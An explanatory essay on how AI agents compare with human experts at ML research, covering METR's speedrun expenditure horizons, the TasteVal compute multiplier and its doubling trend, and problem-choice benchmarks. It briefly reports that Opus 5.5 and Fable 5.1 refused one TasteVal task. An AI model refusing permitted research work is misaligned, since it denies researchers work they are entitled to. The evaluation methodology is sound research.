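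Measured by size, about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and 50% of GPT-5.5's would have been mergeable. METR's table of horizons doesn't adjust for this, even though the human price comes entirely from records that the maintainer accepted. A fairer comparison would count only the agents' mergeable gains, which are about 0.9% and 0.5% respectively. At $2,500 for each 1%, the horizons could then be at most about $2,250 and $1,250.

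The maintainer described the agents' changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs" and thought they would help less with other models. That fits the skill explanation. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants of its solution, most of them new combinations of a few settings. The human contributors often worked on one GPU, and one of them looked for anomalies in the model's weights before forming a hypothesis. Still, some human records also came mostly from tuning.

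### What METR's study can't settle

Agents might already know the answers. METR first started the agents from a November 2024 record, but Opus 4.7 recalled later records by name and applied them, so METR set those runs aside. When METR started them from the March 2026 record, no model showed any knowledge of later ones. The models may still have been trained on the speedrun itself, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has said whether it does this. METR suggests in one place that such training would inflate an agent's early gains and in another that it would make the horizon unrepresentatively short, so the direction of the effect on the horizon is unclear.

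The starting code also included some work by agents, such as a record from January or later that an AI system helped set. According to the apple-picking model, this would have left fewer easy improvements for METR's agents and shortened their horizons. An older starting point would avoid that problem, but models would be more likely to have seen the later records.

METR tested agents working alone, while laboratories mostly have people and agents work together. If people used agents sensibly, the combination should beat either one alone at any budget. METR notes that this doesn't always happen, citing its own trial with experienced developers.

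The study removes two of the flaws in earlier comparisons, since the contributors had months to learn the code and weren't working in eight-hour blocks. At METR's central price, the agents still fell behind after a few thousand dollars. This is the best evidence so far that their deficit on larger budgets reflects a real limit of those models, although METR estimated the human baseline from interviews and an AI judge instead of timing people.

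Agents' gains might slow without ever stopping. For the newer models, METR describes gains that grew roughly with the logarithm of spending, so each doubling of the budget added a similar amount. Human gains that rise in a straight line will still overtake a curve like that. Runs of $10,000 are too small to distinguish the logarithmic curve from the apple-picking model's, which levels off completely.

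The newest models METR tested were also already behind the frontier. The technology site The Decoder noted in *METR introduces a new metric* that METR did not test Fable 5, Opus 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The AI company Prime Intellect has run these models on a different track of the speedrun, where contributors mainly change the optimiser and compete on the number of training steps.

In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (May 2026), Opus 4.7 reached 2,930 steps, beating the human baseline of 2,990. The two agents tested ran about 10,000 experiments between them, using around 14,000 GPU-hours. When the company later compared 18 models in *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, the human record stood at 2,600 steps and none of the leading agents had matched it. People seem to have retaken the lead, which fits the pattern of agents leading on small budgets and people on large ones,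 though the people may have had help from AI or borrowed the agents' ideas.

The later study also tested much longer runs. Starting from 3,290 steps, Fable 5 removed 280 in the first day and a total of 564 in almost nine days, or 82% of the distance to the human record. After the first day, it improved at about an eighth of the first day's rate. These figures are each model's best result, so they overstate the models' typical performance. They also include no human costs, so they can't be used to calculate an expenditure horizon.

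### Experiments that would separate the explanations

Evaluators could begin by giving both sides equal preparation. A random half of the baseliners would get a paid day with the code before the clock starts, and the agent would get notes from an earlier, unscored session. If the agents' early lead comes from the time newcomers spend reading the code, it should shrink sharply against prepared people. If the lead stays the same, agents are faster at finding the easy improvements. *TasteVal* pays its experts to prepare, but has no unprepared group to compare them with.

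Agents and people should also know their budget and scoring rule in advance, as METR recommends. Different people would work under limits of 2, 8 and 32 hours, and one person would do each 32-hour attempt from start to finish. If one person working for 32 hours does much better than the best of four people working for eight hours each, people are building on their earlier work. If not, and people still overtake agents at 32 hours, best-of-$k$ scoring is the more likely cause.

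To find out whether agents have a ceiling, evaluators would need to run each model several times, on budgets well above $10,000 and in more than one harness. They would also have to re-score the solutions, because GPT-5's progress looked real until METR re-scored its solutions. If the curve levelled off at the same speed-up in every harness, that would point to a limit of the model. If it kept rising in a better harness, the test would have caused the earlier plateau.

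Evaluators could also test the apple-picking model more directly. They could take two equally fast versions of a program, one improved only by people and the other partly by an agent, and start fresh agents from each. If the model is right, the agents should gain much less on the version that an agent has already worked on. The design explanation gives no reason to expect a difference, provided the evaluators re-score both results.

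These experiments are expensive, but not out of proportion to what METR has already spent. The human part, with four people for each combination of time limit and preparation, would take 24 people and 432 hours for a single task, including eight hours of preparation for each of 12 people. At $150 an hour, that is about $65,000, roughly the combined spending limit of METR's six agent runs. Groups of four would reveal only large differences, and a single task could easily be unusual.

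## Measuring research judgement with coding held equal

Even if evaluators ran all of those experiments, they would not learn which parts of the research process agents are good at. RE-Bench and the NanoGPT speedrun each give a single score for deciding what to try, writing the code and interpreting the results, so a fast programmer with poor ideas can look like a good researcher.

Suppose an expert and an agent each have ten ideas for improving a model, and two of the ten work. The expert would try the good ideas second and third, and the agent would try them eighth and ninth. The expert needs four hours to code an idea, and the agent needs 20 minutes. If experiments take almost no time to run, then in an eight-hour test the expert tries two ideas and finds one that works, while the agent tries all ten, finds both, and wins despite its worse judgement.

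Now suppose each experiment takes five GPU-hours, and each side has 40 GPU-hours and plenty of time to write code. Each can try eight ideas. The expert finds both good ones after 15 GPU-hours, while the agent finds only one, on its last attempt. A laboratory whose agents write code quickly is more likely to run short of computing than of code, so it needs to know which side wastes fewer experiments.

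Researchers call this kind of judgement *research taste*. *TastyBench*, an earlier benchmark, described taste as a multiplier on computing power, because a model that picks the right experiments learns more from the same hardware. *TasteVal* measures that multiplier relative to human experts.

### The same coder for people and models

*TasteVal*, built by Oliver Jaffe and Dane Sherburn of P-Zero Research, separates research decisions from coding. A human or model competitor decides which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, but never writes code. The same coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8 running in Claude Code, does the programming for every competitor and isn't told whether its instructions come from a person or a model.

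The competitor describes an experiment in words. The coder implements it, runs it on a single graphics processor and reports the results. During the run, the competitor can follow the training curves and cancel the experiment if it looks hopeless. The competitor then reads the report and designs the next experiment. This continues until 40 GPU-hours or 120 clock hours have been used, whichever comes first.

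Several rules keep the coder's own judgement from affecting the results. The coder may not run extra experiments, suggest next steps or fill in important gaps. If a description leaves out something important, the coder marks the experiment as failed and explains what was missing. A second AI model screens the descriptions and rejects any that are too vague or that dictate the code. A third checks the coder's reports for advice and for test scores that the competitor isn't supposed to see.

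Jaffe and Sherburn keep the eight tasks private so that no model can train on them. The tasks include choosing training data, fine-tuning models and defending models against hostile prompts. Their paper includes one task they designed but didn't use, in which the competitor chooses 500 million tokens of training text from about five billion tokens of raw web pages in nine languages. A fixed script trains a small model on the selection, and the score is the model's average loss across the languages. The pool has 1.21 billion tokens of German but only 12 million of Zulu, so the competitor must decide how much to repeat the rare languages as well as which pages to keep.

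The paper's example of a sensible first experiment is to take an equal share of each language with no filtering, then judge every later choice against that starting point. Competitors see their score on one set of held-out text throughout, but their final result comes from another set that they never see.

The 24 experts had research experience directly related to their tasks and had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Jaffe and Sherburn paid each of them to spend 4 to 16 hours reading about the relevant field and writing a short literature review. The experts knew the problem only in outline at that stage. At least two experts then attempted each task, with the same coder and budgets as the models. They could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results.

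### Working out the compute multiplier

Scores on different tasks need a common scale, so 0 stands for a deliberately weak solution and 1 for the best expert's final result. The compute multiplier compares two runs at the lower of their final scores, $s$:

$$\text{compute multiplier} = \frac{\text{GPU-hours the expert needs to reach } s}{\text{GPU-hours the model needs to reach } s}.$$

In the earlier example, a model had a multiplier of 2 because it took 20 GPU-hours to reach the score an expert finished with after 40. In the paper's version, that model keeps improving and finishes at 1.5, so its *performance multiplier*, which compares final scores and ignores compute, is 1.5.

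If a model does worse than the expert, its compute multiplier is the GPU-hours the expert needed to match the model's final score, divided by the GPU-hours the model used. For example, if a model finishes at 0.6 after using its full 40 GPU-hours, and the expert passed 0.6 after 10, the multiplier is 10/40 = 0.25. Each model attempts each task six times. The published figure is the geometric mean over those runs and then over the tasks, so a run twice as efficient as the expert cancels out a run that is half as efficient.

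The method fails when the model is much weaker or much stronger than the expert. A model that never reaches the score of the expert's first submission gets the same multiplier however bad it is. A model that passes the expert's final score early gets no credit for any further improvement. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore use GPT-4, the experts and Claude Opus 5 as reference points. They compare each model with the reference point closest to it in release date and then convert the result into human units.

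Suppose a new model is 1.5 times as efficient as Opus 5. To compare it with the experts, the evaluators need a third model measured against both Opus 5 and the experts. If that model is 0.9 times as efficient as the experts and 0.6 times as efficient as Opus 5, then Opus 5 is 0.9/0.6 = 1.5 times as efficient as the experts, and the new model is 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 times as efficient. These numbers are invented, but the figures for the newest models are calculated this way, not measured directly against the experts. The conversion assumes that the ratio between the two baselines is the same at every score. That is a strong assumption, and the ratio varies up to ninefold between tasks.

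### Results

Jaffe and Sherburn tested 20 models released between 2023 and 2026. These are some of the results:

| Model | Compute multiplier | 95% interval | Final score relative to the best expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.03 | 0.01–0.08 | 0.22 |
| o1 | 0.07 | 0.03–0.14 | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 | 0.06–0.21 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 | 0.16–0.54 | 0.70 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 0.45–1.78 | 1.01 |
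| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 | 0.77–3.02 | 1.13 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 | 0.75–3.70 | 1.09 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.15–4.37 | 1.14 |

The experts needed an estimated 7% of o1's compute budget, or less than three GPU-hours, to match what o1 achieved in 40. Opus 5.5 needed less than half the experts' compute to reach the same score, and is the only model in the table whose interval lies entirely above 1. It is unclear whether Astra and Fable 5.1 are ahead of the best experts.

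The intervals are wide mainly because there are only eight tasks and a model's multipliers often differ by orders of magnitude between tasks. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 also refused one of the tasks, so their figures rest on seven. Scoring every model on the same seven tasks hardly changes Opus 5.5's multiplier, which becomes 2.25.

These results don't show people overtaking agents on larger budgets. On the four tasks for which the paper plots scores against spending, Opus 5.5 consistently beat the best expert at lower cost, so its expenditure horizon has no finite value within the budgets tested. Opus 5.5's multiplier stayed between 2.0 and 2.4 when Jaffe and Sherburn cut all the runs short at any point from 10 GPU-hours onwards. People could still overtake agents beyond 40 GPU-hours. The tasks may also suit agents better than the NanoGPT speedrun does, because competitors begin with an untouched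 problem, while the speedrun's code already contained almost two years of improvements.

### Why the two trends differ

The compute multiplier of the best models has doubled every 3.0 months (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0) since GPT-5.2 came out in December 2025. Before that, it doubled every 14 months. Final scores from the same runs have doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no significant acceleration.

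The likely explanation is that the expert's score curve flattens. The first gains on a task come quickly and later ones take much longer, so the same percentage improvement in a model's final score is worth more and more expert GPU-hours. Four invented models show the effect:

| Model | Final score | GPU-hours the expert took to reach that score | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 3 | 0.075 |
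| B | 0.63 | 5 | 0.125 |
| C | 0.79 | 11 | 0.275 |
| D | 1.00 | 40 | 1.00 |

Each model's final score is about 26% higher than the previous model's, while the compute multiplier grows by a factor of 1.7, then 2.2, then 3.6.

Once a model beats the expert, its multiplier depends on how early it passes the expert's final score. If the model's curve is nearly flat by then, finishing a little higher can mean passing that score many hours earlier.

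The published figures fit this account. Between o1 and GPT-5, the final score rose 2.4-fold while the compute multiplier rose only 1.7-fold. Between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.5, the final score rose by 13% while the compute multiplier rose 2.7-fold.

A multiplier of 2.30 means that a laboratory using Opus 5.5 could reach the expert's result in less than half the time on the same processor, not that Opus 5.5 does research 2.3 times as well as an expert. If the laboratory spent the full 40 GPU-hours, its result would be about 14% better on the paper's scale. The time saving matters more to someone short of computing, and the 14% improvement matters more to someone who wants the best possible result on one problem.

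The choice of experts affects how fast the multipliers grow less than it affects their size. If better experts had needed half as much computing at every score, every multiplier would be half as large. Opus 5.5 would drop to 1.15, a lead too small to distinguish from a tie, but the doubling time would still be three months. Real experts would probably differ more at some scores than at others, and Jaffe and Sherburn warn that a different baseline could change the doubling time too. When they varied the yardsticks and the way they fitted the trend, the median doubling time stayed between 2.5 and 3.0 months.

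### Which side the design favours

The human baseline is the best expert's result on each task, while a model's score is its average over six runs. With 24 experts and eight tasks, the baseline is the best of three experts on average. If experts' results follow a bell curve, the best of three should be about 0.85 standard deviations above a typical expert. The calculation in the paper's appendix is even harder for a model to match, because at each score it uses the least computing that any expert needed. Different experts may therefore set the baseline at low and high scores.

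A model with a multiplier of 1 is therefore better than a typical expert. It is hard to say how much better, because the main results include no figure for a typical expert, but the paper reports large differences between people.

The models' runs also cost far less. An expert's run cost $9,123 on average, most of it salary at $119 an hour, while a run by Opus 5.5 cost $282. For the price of one expert run, a laboratory could run Opus 5.5 about 32 times and keep the best result. But those runs would use about 1,280 GPU-hours in total, so the expert and the model would no longer have the equal computing that the multiplier depends on.

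The laboratory could instead spend the extra money on thinking. Jaffe and Sherburn tried this with Opus 5, in a harness that didn't let it sit idle during an experiment until it had generated 200,000 tokens. On six tasks this made it 1.38 times as efficient for 53% more money, but the interval was 0.86 to 2.18, so the gain could be due to chance. The multiplier rose more clearly with ordinary effort settings, from 0.58 at low effort to 0.97 at medium and 1.29 at the maximum. More spending would therefore probably widen the models' lead, but 32 times the spending is far more than anyone has tested.

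Other parts of the design put the experts at a disadvantage. Researchers now use AI to read papers and discuss ideas, so banning AI help in designing experiments makes the baseline weaker than the staff of a real laboratory.

The experts also had to learn an unusual way of working. In the best expert runs, the screening model rejected an average of 5.6 descriptions, compared with 0.5 for Opus 5.5. Three quarters of the rejections of experts' descriptions were for missing detail, and the rate fell by 69% between the first ten GPU-hours and the last ten. Rejected experiments used no GPU time, so Jaffe and Sherburn don't regard them as clear evidence that the design held people back. Still, an expert who is learning what to tell the coder has less attention for the research.

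Not seeing the code may have hurt experts more than models. Both could ask a separate AI model about the coder's progress. All 24 experts did so, asking a median of 28 questions each. Models asked questions in only 69% of their runs, with a median of four in those runs.

To check whether the split held models back, Jaffe and Sherburn had Opus 4.8 do the whole job, including the coding. Its multiplier was 0.80, compared with 0.84 when it worked through the coder, and the difference is well within the noise. Working alone, it ran about three times as many training runs but scored its work half as often. This is good evidence that the split doesn't make models look worse than they are. Experts did not do an equivalent test with their own code, so how much the split held people back is unknown.

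### Clean scores

Scoring on the benchmark's tasks usually takes less than ten minutes, has little noise and uses data that closely resemble the hidden test. By contrast, researchers at the frontier often have to invent their own measure of progress and find out later that it was misleading.

Jaffe and Sherburn made harder versions of four tasks to see how much this mattered. In these versions, the competitor knew that a hidden score existed but not how it worked, and had no validation data. The multiplier fell by more than half for both models, from 1.12 to 0.54 for Opus 5 and from 0.14 to 0.057 for the older Opus 4.5. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant, and the intervals include anything from a loss of more than four fifths to no loss.

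Both models responded by building their own tests. Opus 5 often used public data that resembled its guess about the hidden test. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of its training data, and scores on that part often predicted the real score badly.

No expert attempted the harder versions, so the new multipliers compare a model that couldn't see its score with people who could. If experts would also have needed twice as much computing without a visible score, Opus 5's multiplier would return to about 1.1. It would stay near 0.5 if their experience with unreliable measures had kept them from needing more. Models probably rely on clean scores, but the experiment doesn't show that they rely on them more than people do. Testing a few experts on the four harder tasks would settle much of this.

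### How experts and models worked

Jaffe and Sherburn also read transcripts of the runs and found that models were worse than experts at judging whether a result was meaningful. In the strongest human runs they reviewed, the expert first measured how much scores varied when nothing changed, then ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed (the number that fixes the random choices in training).

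The experts also tended to change one thing at a time, while Fable 5.1 put several training runs into a single experiment. As a result, Fable 5.1 cancelled experiments less often, usually only because of a bug. The best experts proposed about 49 experiments per run and cancelled 5.4, compared with 24 and 0.6 for Fable 5.1.

Fable 5.1 did at least as well as the best experts despite these habits. One reason may be that the tasks' scoring has little noise, so an apparent improvement is usually real and not checking it does little harm. Not checking would do more harm in noisier work, such as the training speedrun in *Open-Endedness Bench*.

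The best ideas in the benchmark, from both models and humans, were not very original. Jaffe and Sherburn had Fable 5 sort 540 final submissions by models into four groups. *Tuned* submissions followed an existing recipe, *composed* ones combined published methods, *modified* ones changed the structure of a method, and *invented* ones contained something new to the literature. No submission by a model or a human counted as invented. The human submissions were 20% tuned, 72% composed and 8% modified.

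If people's main advantage over agents is deeper ideas, they barely used it in this benchmark. Perhaps 40 GPU-hours on one processor is too little for such ideas to improve results, or perhaps experts rarely have them within a few days. Either way, the benchmark mostly compares how well people and models choose and combine known methods, and the models' lead should be read with that in mind.

In another test, models had to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from the main runs before seeing the results. This skill is useful because researchers can skip experiments whose outcomes they can predict. The best models' error was about halfway between the error from guessing that each score will equal the previous one and the minimum error that random variation allows. Nobody asked the experts to make the same predictions, so we don't know whether that is a good result.

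### Choosing the problem

All eight tasks specify what the competitor should improve and how the evaluators will measure it. A researcher's most important decision is often an earlier one, which problem deserves a month of work. *TasteVal* doesn't test that decision, work that requires coordinating with other people or agents, or experiments that need many processors.

A fair human baseline for choosing problems is hard to build because the value of a choice may take years to become clear. Anthropic's benchmark TASTE avoids the wait by using experts' opinions. Experienced safety researchers rated proposals for AI safety experiments written by Claude Opus 4.6, which produced 92 pairs with a preferred proposal in each. Anthropic estimates that another researcher would agree with the preferred choice 77% of the time. Its model Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time at its highest effort setting and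 48% at its lowest, compared with 50% expected by chance.

The human figure of 77% somewhat overstates how well people do. Researchers' first ratings agreed with those of other researchers only 53% of the time. Anthropic raised agreement by having the raters discuss their scores and by dropping the ones they felt unsure about, so the 77% covers only cases that people can agree on. It also measures only agreement, since the benchmark doesn't test whether the preferred proposals lead to better research.

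*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu, Ning and colleagues, 2026) gave six language models the literature of four research areas as of 2025, collected more than 90,000 proposals, and scored them by how closely they matched what the same research communities published in 2026. The models fell well short of the human communities, both in the papers they cited and in the ideas they proposed.

This measure favours people even more strongly, because its target is whatever people chose to work on. A proposal better than anything published in 2026 would score badly. Researchers in one field also read the same papers and attend the same conferences, which makes them good at predicting one another whether or not their choices are wise. The result is reasonable evidence that models don't choose problems as people do, but weaker evidence that they choose worse ones.

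The missing measurement matters most when people use the compute multiplier to forecast AI progress. Jaffe and Sherburn put their growth rate into the AI Futures Model, a simulation of how AI research might speed up as AI takes over more of it. This moved the median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call the result a naive extrapolation. It assumes that the recent trend continues and that models are improving as fast at choosing problems as at designing experiments. If they are improving more slowly at choosing problems, the 2028 date is too early.
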